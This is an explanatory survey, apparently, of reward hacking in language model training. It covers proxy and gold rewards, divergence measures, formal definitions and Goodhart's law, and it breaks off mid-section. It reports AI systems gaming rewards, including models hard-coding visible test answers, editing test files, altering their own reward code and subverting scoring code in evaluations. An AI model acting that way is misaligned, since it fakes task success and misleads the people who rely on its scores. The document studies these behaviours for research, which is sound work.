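# Reward hacking in language model training: how it is defined, how it is measured, and how proxy rewards differ from true objectives

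## What a reward stands for when a language model is trained

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a machine learning system a high score without producing what its designers wanted the score to measure. Language models are prone to it because nobody can write down "a helpful answer" or "working code" as a quantity to maximise, so developers train on something they can compute. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests (small programs that check other programs) as a proxy for working code. Such measures only partly track the quality developers want, and training a model to score higher on them also strengthens any other behaviour that raises the score.

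OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known early case of reward hacking, which comes from the video game CoastRunners. Players race boats, and most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the others. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that points would reflect progress in the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark. Their agent settled in an isolated lagoon, where it circled, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The learning algorithm worked as intended by raising the score, which was on average 20 percent higher than human players achieved, even though the agent caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track.

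### Sampling, scoring, updating

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a response gives the probability of the whole response to a prompt. The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses. The *reference policy* is the model at the start of training on a reward, usually after it has learned from a large body of text and from examples of good answers.

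Training on a reward repeats a short cycle. The current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and a scoring procedure gives each response a number, the reward. An update to the model's weights makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, and the updated policy generates the next batch of responses. In the simplest version, only the number passes from the scorer to the policy. If one response gets 0.9 for a sound argument and another gets 0.9 for a flattering tone, the update favours both.

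Three algorithms recur in the literature. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) runs this cycle while limiting how far each update can move the policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. DPO (direct preference optimisation) skips the scoring step and adjusts the policy directly on pairs of responses ranked in advance.

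### Where the score comes from

The classic source is a *reward model*, a network that predicts which response people will prefer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built one for summaries of Reddit posts. Hired labellers read a post with two summaries and picked the better one; the published dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons. To turn choices into scores, the researchers used what statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a strength r and ties the probability of a preference to the difference in strength:

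P(labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When the two scores are equal, the formula predicts that labellers will choose A half the time. When A's score is higher by 1, it predicts that they will choose A 73% of the time, and when it is higher by 2, 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the actual choice.

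The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. A raw reward of 3.2 therefore has no meaning until someone chooses a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written summaries to zero. A reward model also learns whatever wins comparisons in its data, plus some errors of its own. When labellers improved a summary with an edit that also shortened it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. A policy trained against that model can therefore gain reward from length alone.

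*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) uses "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) to mean the whole procedure of collecting human feedback, fitting a reward model to it and optimising a policy against that model.

A second source of reward replaces the labeller with a *judge*, another language model prompted to grade responses, often against a *rubric*, a list of criteria. A rubric for a summary might give points for naming the main event and deduct points for invented details. Judges are cheap and fast, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the score also depends on what the judge overlooks and which wording it favours.

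The third source of reward is a program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against unit tests. Wang and colleagues argue that such checks are narrow, because a lucky guess preceded by invented reasoning passes a check on the final answer just as a valid derivation does. The checks look objective, though, and many people assume that they resist hacking.

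### Proxy reward, gold reward and true objective

The *proxy reward* is the score that training optimises, whatever its source. The *true objective* is what the developers or users want, and no available score captures it fully. To check whether the proxy reward has diverged from the true objective, researchers need a more trusted score that training did not optimise, called the *gold reward*.

| | Summarising a post | Writing a function |
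|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | The reward model's score for the summary | The share of visible tests that the code passes |
| Gold reward | Labellers' choices between fresh pairs of summaries | The share of hidden tests that the code passes |
| True objective | Someone who reads only the summary learns what the post says | The code does what its user needs, on every input it will meet |

"Gold" describes the role a scorer plays in a measurement and does not mean that its scores are true, so the same scorer can be gold in one study and a proxy in another. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as their gold standard and trained smaller reward models on its labels. OpenAI had originally built that model as a proxy for human labellers.

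Human judgement is also an imperfect guide to the truth. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgement and hired labellers because they lacked the time to make all the comparisons themselves. On a shared set of comparisons, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Errors that every rater makes are worse than disagreement, because agreement rates don't reveal them. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit.

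What a study can report, then, is the *proxy–gold gap*, the difference between the two scores on the same responses. Simple arithmetic shows what this leaves out:

proxy − true = (proxy − gold) + (gold − true)

The study measures the first bracket but leaves the second unknown. If labellers and the reward model both give higher scores to a confident tone, a policy's answers can become more confident and less accurate while the measured gap stays near zero. The subtraction also requires a common scale, which reward models do not have by default. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model so that the starting policy's average score was zero, then rescaled the scores before comparing them.

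### How far the policy has moved

Since the gap tends to change as training goes on, researchers want to plot it against some measure of how much optimisation has taken place. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the policy π and the reference policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The divergence uses the natural logarithm, so its unit is the nat. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If a policy dropped responses that account for half of the reference policy's probability and doubled the probability of each of the others, its divergence would be log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

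The same quantity can be used as a penalty during training. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted β·log [π(y) / π₀(y)] from the reward of each response, with β setting the strength of the penalty. They intended the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a few outputs and to keep those outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on. The policy that maximises the penalised reward has π(y) proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β), which depends on the reward model's score r(y) but not on the true objective. If one response scores β higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e (about 2.7) times what it was under π₀.

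Optimisation does not even require training. In *best-of-n* sampling, the reference policy produces n responses and the one with the highest proxy reward goes to the user. The weights stay the same, yet the selected responses follow a new distribution, and its divergence from the old one has a neat formula. Rank all possible responses by proxy reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere. All n draws land below a point u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's position has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, against a density of 1 for a single draw. The average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over winners is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and that last average is −1/n. Hence

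KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000, this gives 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats. The KL gained from increasing n diminishes quickly. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000 and reached only about 10 nats.

The formula is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers have treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most choose the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The derivation above fails in this case because a single output covers half of the ranking scale. The formula is close to exact when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. With n = 1,000, that probability must be far below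 one in a million. This condition plausibly holds for a paragraph of free prose but fails for a yes-or-no verdict.

KL divergence also measures how far a policy has moved, but not in which direction, and a policy can move in ways that change neither the proxy nor the gold reward. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable effect. They conclude that KL is suitable for comparing how hard a policy has been optimised within one method, but not across different methods.

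### Goodhart's law

The expectation that a proxy will diverge from the true objective under optimization predates language models. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, traces it to Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control. The popular version, which Lambert credits to Hoskin (1996), is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

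Goodhart's law applies to a reward because the reward may correlate with quality in one population of responses but not in another. Among the reference policy's ordinary responses, those with high scores may really be better. Optimisation then produces responses that were rare or absent in that population, so the correlation cannot be relied on to predict their quality. In many experiments, the gold reward rises at first and later falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. This later stage is called *over-optimisation*.

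Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy has become better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts. Holding back some prompts, the standard precaution against overfitting, therefore does not expose the problem, and a different scorer is needed.

### Neighbouring terms

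*Specification gaming* is the term closest in meaning to reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their "specification" includes the training environment as well as the reward, so a simulated robot that slides along the ground by exploiting a physics bug counts. When the loophole is in a score, as with the boat in the lagoon, the two terms describe the same thing.

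*Reward tampering* is narrower. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term only for interference with the process that produces the reward: the code of the reward function, the feedback that trains it, or the information it receives. This excludes gaming a reward function that the agent leaves intact. On a coding task, a model that writes special cases for the visible tests is gaming them, while a model that edits the test file so that everything passes is tampering. Krakovna and colleagues count tampering as a kind of specification gaming, and both behaviours are reward hacking in the broad sense because they raise the proxy reward and fail the true objective. Some evidence suggests that gaming can lead to tampering. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an experiment in which models trained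 where minor gaming was rewarded, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, occasionally went on to alter the code of their own reward function.

*Goal misgeneralisation* is a different failure because it can happen even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in that order, and the agent could earn reward by following it. When the researchers swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it just as skilfully and accumulated negative reward. In practice, the two failures can be told apart by the score, which was high for the boat and low for the sphere agent.

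The terminology is still unsettled. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes a flawed specification, which a model can game, from an underspecified one, which leaves several goals consistent with the training data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead treats reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, and Wang and colleagues list all of these terms as synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking. The distinctions matter for measurement. Comparing proxy and gold reward on the training prompts can expose gaming and tampering, but it would have found no fault in the sphere agent, which did what its designers wanted during training and failed only when they changed its surroundings.

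## Formal definitions of reward hacking and what each can prove

Researchers have applied the term "reward hacking" to pairs of reward functions, trained policies, parts of a training run and single responses, and a model that counts as reward hacking under one definition may not under another. Two of the definitions in use come with theorems. The others are rules for recognising cases, and they are only as reliable as the gold reward or the person applying them.

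### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π. A proxy and a true reward form a *hackable* pair, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

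Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such policies, the pair of reward functions is *unhackable*, and improving the proxy within the set can never reduce the true reward. Skalse and colleagues left the training algorithm out of the definition because they consider deep reinforcement learning too poorly understood to predict which policies it will pass through.

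They illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. Switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy score never reduces the value to the owner, so the pair of proxy and true reward is unhackable. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but is worth less to the owner (1 versus 2).

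A *simplification* is a proxy that turns some of the true reward's preferences into ties without reversing any preference or splitting any tie. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to each room is a simplification. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the kitchen (1) below the other two rooms together (2), while the true reward ranks the kitchen (3) above them (2.5).

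These proxies are safe only if the robot never acts at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and also cleans the bedroom half the time, averages 0.5 on the proxy that ignores the kitchen and 1.5 on the true reward. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both. Switching from the first robot to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so this pair of rewards is hackable.

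Language models act at random in this sense because they sample their responses. For such policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that an unhackable pair is nearly always trivial, meaning that either one reward is constant or both rewards put all policies in the same order. The proof is short for a model answering a single prompt. Suppose a pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and some policy is worst under both. Consider a blend that answers as the best policy would with probability λ and as the worst policy would otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both expected rewards rise linearly from minimum to maximum. Any other policy π matches the blend's proxy reward at some λ = a and its true reward at some λ = b. If a and b differed, the blend with λ halfway between them would score higher than π on one reward and lower on the other, which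 would make the pair hackable. So a = b for every policy, and the two rewards differ only in scale and zero point.

This condition is strict. Suppose three responses have true scores of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy scores of 0, 1 and 3, so the proxy ranks them correctly. A policy that always gives the middle response earns 1 on both rewards. A policy that gives the best response 45% of the time and the worst response otherwise earns 1.35 on the proxy but 0.9 on the true reward. This pair of rewards is therefore hackable, even though fully optimising the proxy would lead to the best response.

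Narrowing the set of policies seldom makes a pair of rewards unhackable. The theorem covers any set with some volume in the space of policies, including all policies that come close to the best proxy reward and all nearly deterministic policies. It also covers all policies within a fixed KL divergence of a reference policy that gives every response some probability, so a KL penalty cannot make a pair unhackable. However, Skalse and colleagues proved that on a finite set of policies that do not all behave identically, every true reward has a non-trivial unhackable partner. The policies given by best-of-n at n = 1, 4 and 16 form such a set, but a model in training can move through a continuum of policies.

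The theorem rules out a blanket guarantee against hacking. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" because it is symmetric. A behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward makes a pair of reward functions hackable, even if training would never find that behaviour. For example, solving climate change might fit this description for an agent trained to wash dishes, but the agent is unlikely to learn to do it. They suggest ignoring reversals that reduce true reward by less than some ε, or weighting each reversal by the chance that training encounters it. They also stress that a hackable pair is far from guaranteed to lead to hacking. They advise using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment.

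### Correlated proxies

A definition under which almost every proxy is hackable cannot distinguish useful proxies from useless ones. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the extreme example of a proxy equal to the negative of the true reward. Optimising this proxy lowers the true reward, but nobody would call this reward hacking, because the proxy was never a reasonable one.

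Their definition has two parts. First, the proxy must correlate positively with the true reward (r > 0) over the prompts and responses that the reference policy produces. Second, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. They set the threshold there because developers would then have done better not to optimise for the proxy. A proxy is hackable if some policy with the highest attainable proxy reward earns less true reward than the reference policy.

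Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate well under ordinary driving. But a policy trained on speed makes the automated cars block the on-ramps, so the motorway runs freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. They found the same pattern in four other settings, including one with a language model, where the two rewards correlated at first but training on the proxy then brought the true reward below that of the reference policy.

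The correlation also leads to a bound on the damage. Let P and T be the proxy and true rewards, each shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy π₀. Now write the proxy as r times the true reward plus a remainder:

P = r·T + E

Since the correlation of P and T is r, the remainder E is uncorrelated with T. It has mean 0 under π₀ and variance 1 − r². Let a bar denote an average under the new policy π. Because P and T average zero under π₀, the averages P̄ and T̄ are the policy's gains in proxy and true reward, measured in standard deviations, and

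P̄ = r·T̄ + Ē

The danger is that Ē accounts for most of the proxy gain. To limit it, write Ē as a sum over responses and split each term into two factors:

Ē = Σ (π − π₀)·E = Σ [√π₀ · E] · [(π − π₀)/√π₀]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a sum of products is at most the product of the two root sums of squares, then gives Ē ≤ √((1 − r²)·χ²). Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the reference policy:

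χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ (π(y) − π₀(y))² / π₀(y)

Substituting this limit and solving for the true gain gives the theorem:

T̄ ≥ (P̄ − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r

If the right-hand side is positive, the policy has improved on the reference policy in true reward, even though nobody measured the true reward of its responses. The largest improvement the bound can guarantee is smaller for a weak proxy than for a strong one, despite the division by r. P̄ can never exceed √χ², so the right-hand side is at most √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, a factor that is 0.5 at r = 0.8 and only 0.1 at r = 0.2.

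The guarantee disappears quickly as optimisation increases. For best-of-n, squaring the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, averaging over u from 0 to 1 and subtracting 1 gives χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If r is 0.9 and proxy scores follow a normal distribution, best-of-16 has a guaranteed true gain of 0.66 standard deviations, but the bound for best-of-64 is negative and does not guarantee any gain. The actual gain may still be large, since the bound is calculated for the most harmful remainder consistent with r. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues also constructed cases in which a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero.

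The correlation r has two further weaknesses. Developers can estimate it by collecting gold scores for a sample of the reference policy's responses, but the estimate measures correlation with the gold reward, not with the true objective. The definition also pools all prompts, so a proxy can have a fairly high r just by scoring answers to easy prompts above answers to hard ones, even if its scores don't separate good answers from bad ones on any single prompt. Such a proxy can't guide a policy toward better answers, because training changes the policy's responses and not the prompts it receives.

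### Why the χ² divergence replaces KL

Training with human feedback usually penalises KL divergence, which grows too slowly to support a bound like this one. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response once in a million samples and the new policy gives it once in a hundred. The KL divergence is about 0.08 nats, which most practitioners would consider negligible, while χ² is about 100. With r = 0.8, the remainder has variance 0.36, so its value on that single response can be as high as 600, because 600² times one in a million is 0.36. Since the new policy gives the response 1% of the time, its average proxy reward can rise by 6 standard deviations with no gain in true reward. Making the response rarer still under the reference policy lets this rise grow without limit while KL stays small, so a correlation and a KL divergence together cannot bound the loss of true reward.

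In the language-model experiment, the χ² penalty did only slightly better than the KL penalty, a smaller difference than this argument might suggest. The reference policy had a median true reward of 16.37, and optimisation with no penalty reduced it to 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94. Each penalty had five runs, and the standard deviation across the KL runs was 0.27, about twice the gap between the two penalties. The "true" reward was a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on it directly because they had found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

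The choice of penalty mattered more for agents that act over many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the proxy reward prioritized reducing the cost of insulin. Small reductions in each dose kept the policy's action probabilities close to those of the reference policy, but together they led to dangerous glucose levels. Penalizing the difference in action probabilities failed to improve on the reference policy. Penalizing the difference in how often each policy reached each combination of patient state and dose cut the loss in true reward from 72.6 thousand to 47.6 thousand. The two penalties are equivalent when a language model gives one response to one prompt, but they differ when it uses tools or holds a long conversation.

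### The worst true reward consistent with the correlation

Many different true rewards have the same correlation with a given proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Reversing the earlier decomposition shows what that worst case is. Write T = r·P + U, where U is uncorrelated with P and again has variance 1 − r². Part of the policy's movement away from π₀ already shows up in the proxy gain, and only the rest can do damage through U. The guaranteed true gain is then

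T̄ ≥ r·P̄ − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P̄²)

Some true reward with correlation r attains this value, so the correlation alone cannot support a stronger guarantee. The value is never lower than the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues, and both are positive exactly when the proxy gain exceeds √((1 − r²)·χ²). The robust version therefore certifies the same policies as better than the reference policy, but it guarantees them a larger gain and gives training a different objective to maximise.

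In experiments, Liu and colleagues report higher worst-case reward than the earlier method achieved, with competitive true reward. The higher worst-case reward is unsurprising, since they trained on it. Part of the improvement also came from training an auxiliary network more. Both methods use this network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits a situation than the reference policy does, and the earlier work trained it too little. As a result, the earlier method's policies still reached situations that the reference policy almost never did, where a correlation measured on the reference policy places no limit on how bad the true reward can be. Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose r. They tried several values in each setting and kept the one with the best worst-case result, and the chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9.

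### A falling gold curve

Reward hacking can also be defined as over-optimisation, which begins when further training raises the average proxy reward and lowers the average gold reward. This definition applies the hackable-pair condition to an earlier and a later checkpoint (saved versions of the model) from the same run, so it avoids the objection that the pair definition counts behaviours training would never reach. Wang and colleagues similarly describe reward hacking as a systematic shift of probability towards outputs that maximise the proxy and degrade the true reward.

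This definition has no general theorem behind it, but a single run doesn't need one, because enough gold scores at two checkpoints can show that the gold reward fell. They can't show why it fell, since an unstable training run can also damage a model. Averages can also hide hacking. If a policy replaces failed attempts with a mixture of good answers and exploits, the average gold reward rises even as exploits become more common. Laidlaw and colleagues compare the final policy with the start of training, whereas this definition compares it with the best point of the run. A policy can therefore be over-optimised under this definition and still be better than the model it started from.

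### Thresholds on single responses

On tasks with hidden tests, researchers can classify each response separately. The simplest rule, used in *Countdown-Code* (2026), is that a response is a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) allows for graded scores and counts a response as a hack if the proxy reward is at least 0.8 and the gold reward is below 0.1.

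The share of responses that this rule counts as hacks limits a policy's average gold reward. If gold scores lie between 0 and 1 and a share h of responses scores below 0.1, the average cannot exceed 1 − 0.9h. The share can also reveal hacking while the average gold reward is still rising. But the rule does not depend on how a response got its score. A genuine attempt at the task can count as a hack if it has a bug that the visible tests miss, while a program that special-cases most inputs does not count as one if its gold score is 0.15.

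A manual check can show how often a criterion wrongly labels a submission as a hack. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers inspected 400 submissions that an automatic criterion had labelled as hacks and confirmed every one. With no errors in 400, the error rate for hack labels on similar submissions is very probably below 1%. Checking positive labels doesn't measure how many hacks the criterion missed.

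### Definitions by intent

People who evaluate finished models often classify how a model earned its score. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of frontier models, uses the term for exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task's setup instead of solving the problem. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly defines reward hacking as an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, and separates cases by the remedy they need. Developers should change the reward if it is flawed, or fix the environment if the reward is reasonable but the environment contains glitches. The boundary between these cases is fuzzy because the reward and the environment specify the task together.

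The usual statistic here is the *exploit rate*, the share of attempts in which a model raises its score in a way the task's designer did not intend. Its advantage is that it includes exploits that produce a good outcome. For example, a model might copy an answer file left on the test machine, and the copied program may pass every hidden test.

Taken literally, "did not intend" is too broad, because it also covers results that are usually welcome, such as a proof by a method the examiner had never thought of. In practice, raters have to judge whether the designer would have objected to how the model completed the task. Raters can disagree, and no theorem follows from their judgement. Clear task rules and a second rater make the judgement more reliable, but they cannot settle cases on which the designer had no view.

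METR argues that the models knew their behaviour went against the user's intentions, since they could tell this and disavowed the behaviour when asked. Such awareness is relevant to how worried people should be about a model, but it is a poor requirement for reward hacking, because the standard example is the CoastRunners boat circling in the lagoon, and that boat had no concept of what a race was for.

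### One policy, five verdicts

An invented coding task shows how far apart the definitions can be. Visible tests again supply the proxy reward and hidden tests the gold reward, but only the visible tests have a time limit. The reference policy produces four responses:

| Response | Proxy | Gold | Reference policy | After full optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that crashes | 0 | 0 | 85% | 0% |
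| Correct program, too slow for one visible test in five | 0.8 | 1 | 10% | 0% |
| Program with the visible tests' answers written in | 1 | 0 | 4% | 80% |
| Fast, correct program copied from a stray answer file | 1 | 1 | 1% | 20% |

The final column comes from training with a KL penalty and reducing its strength β towards zero. The last two responses tie on the proxy, so their probabilities keep their original ratio of four to one. Average gold reward is 0.11 under the reference policy. It rises to about 0.51 when β is near 0.21, then falls towards 0.20 as β approaches zero.

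| Definition | Verdict on the fully optimised policy or its rewards |
|---|---|
| Hackable pair | Yes: replacing the slow correct program with the written-in answers raises the proxy from 0.8 to 1 and lowers gold from 1 to 0 |
| Correlated proxy, worse than the reference policy | No: the correlation is 0.78, but gold rose from 0.11 to 0.20 |
| Falling gold curve | Yes: gold fell from 0.51 to 0.20 as the proxy kept rising |
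| Proxy at least 0.8, gold below 0.1 | 80% of responses are hacks |
| Route the designer would have rejected | 100% of responses are hacks |

The "no" is the most surprising entry, but the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues confirms it. With a proxy gain of 2.79 standard deviations and a χ² of 19, the bound correctly guarantees a true gain of at least 0.06 standard deviations, even though the policy cheats on every attempt. The actual gain is 0.29 standard deviations. The policy counts as an improvement because the reference policy was so poor. If the reference policy had written the slow correct program 45% of the time, with fewer crashes, its gold reward would have been 0.46, and the same final policy would count as reward hacking. Even with the poor reference policy, the proxy is hackable on their definition, since a policy that always wrote in the answers would earn just as much proxy reward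 and no gold reward.

Stopping training when gold reward peaks would avoid its later fall, but the model would already be hard-coding answers in 41% of its responses, up from 4% in the original model.

### Cheating when no reward is paid

When a finished model cheats on an evaluation, it receives no reward and its weights do not change. Researchers disagree about whether this is reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for exploiting flawed rewards during training, and "specification gaming" for similar behaviour in deployment. Krakovna and colleagues had used "specification gaming" for both, so readers cannot tell from the term alone which is meant.

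The post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* gives the two phenomena different names. *Misspecified-reward exploitation* means that training reinforced a strategy the developers would have preferred not to reward. Showing this requires the model, the reward it trained on and some account of the true reward. *Task gaming* means cheating on a task set in the prompt, and the behaviour alone is enough to show it. The two often coincide, as when a model learns in training to tamper with tests and keeps doing so afterwards. But a preference model that rewards flattery can produce a model that flatters but never cheats on a task. Conversely, models have learned to game tasks from documents about reward hacking, and even from training with perfectly accurate outcome labels.

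METR knowingly uses the broad sense. In a footnote, quoted in a comment on the post, it acknowledges that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations. It takes the cheating as evidence that the models learned to cheat for higher reward in training and continued to do so in the evaluations. The reply to this comment gives another possible explanation, which is that a model rewarded accurately for solving hard problems might have learned to persist at all costs, and might therefore cheat on tasks it cannot solve.

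A practical argument for the broad sense is that when a model exploits a flawed scorer in a coding environment, people should be able to classify the behaviour without knowing whether the score was used in training. The argument is weaker where no score exists. If a user asks a model to fix a program and the model deletes the failing test, the user is not fooled and no scorer has rewarded the deletion. It is hard to identify a proxy that the model has satisfied, so "cheating" describes the case better.

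When an evaluation computes a score, that score can serve as the proxy reward, and both the threshold rule and the intent rule apply unchanged to a finished model. The resulting exploit rate describes the model's behavior, but attributing that behavior to a flawed training reward requires further evidence, such as records of the rewards that similar responses earned in training, or a comparison with a model trained on tasks that offered no way to cheat.

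## Mathematical models of why the true reward falls behind

Mathematical models can predict how the gold reward will change as optimisation gets stronger, which a proof that a proxy is hackable does not do. The models disagree, however. In some, the gold reward keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy. In others, it rises and then returns to its starting level, or falls without limit. Most of the disagreement comes from assumptions about how often the proxy's error (the proxy score minus the gold score) takes extreme values, and whether it is related to the quality of the response.

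### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can fail to achieve the goal. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation reaches unusual cases where the correlation no longer holds. In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the proxy may leave the goal unchanged. In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent deliberately games the proxy.

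Gao and colleagues apply these categories to reward models. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping, which is extremal Goodhart. If informative answers tend to be long, padding an answer raises its score without adding information, which is causal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial Goodhart in their experiments because they considered their models too weak for it. Frontier models that subvert scoring code, as METR describes, are closer to adversarial Goodhart.

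### Independent noise causes a shortfall

The regressional case has a simple formula. Suppose the proxy score P is the gold score G plus noise Z:

P = G + Z

Let G and Z be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0. Now split the gold score into a multiple of the proxy score and a remainder, G = k·P + R, choosing k so that R is uncorrelated with P. This requires k = Cov(G, P)/Var(P). The covariance of G and P is Var(G), because the noise is independent of G. For jointly normal variables, uncorrelated means independent, so R averages zero at every proxy score. Hence

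E[G | P = p] = p · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(Z))

If the gold score and the proxy's error have equal variance, the expected gold score is half the proxy score. In best-of-1,000 sampling, if the gold scores have a standard deviation of 1, the proxy scores have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the winner's proxy score averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6, and its expected gold score is about 2.3. Selecting on the gold score itself would give an average of about 3.24.

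In this model, the expected gold score falls short of the proxy score but always rises with it, because the multiplier is positive. The expected gold score also rises with the proxy score under any independent noise with a log-concave density, a class that includes the normal, uniform and exponential distributions. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that the falling gold scores in their experiments need another explanation, either noise of a different shape or another kind of Goodhart effect.

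*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, since Bayes' rule corrects for it. In the example, halving every proxy score accurately predicts the gold score, but it leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the same response wins. The correction improves the choice only when some scores are known to be noisier than others. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional kind describes only the unavoidable error of an imperfect correlation, whereas Goodhart's law suggests that something unexpected has gone wrong.

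The least realistic assumption for language models is that a reward model's errors are independent of quality. The errors come from features of the text, such as length or a confident tone, that also affect quality.

If the proxy's error is independent of quality, neither best-of-n nor the optimal policy under a KL penalty can push average gold reward below the reference policy's level, even when the distributions are not normal. Both methods multiply the probability of each response by a weight w that is larger for higher proxy scores, and the resulting change in average gold reward is the covariance of G and w under the reference policy. This covariance cannot be negative when the error is independent, because better responses then have higher proxy scores on average and receive larger average weights. Independent error can still make optimisation ineffective or undo earlier gains. Under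 these two methods, a fall below the reference policy, which Laidlaw and colleagues call reward hacking, requires error that depends on quality.

### Extreme errors and the KL penalty

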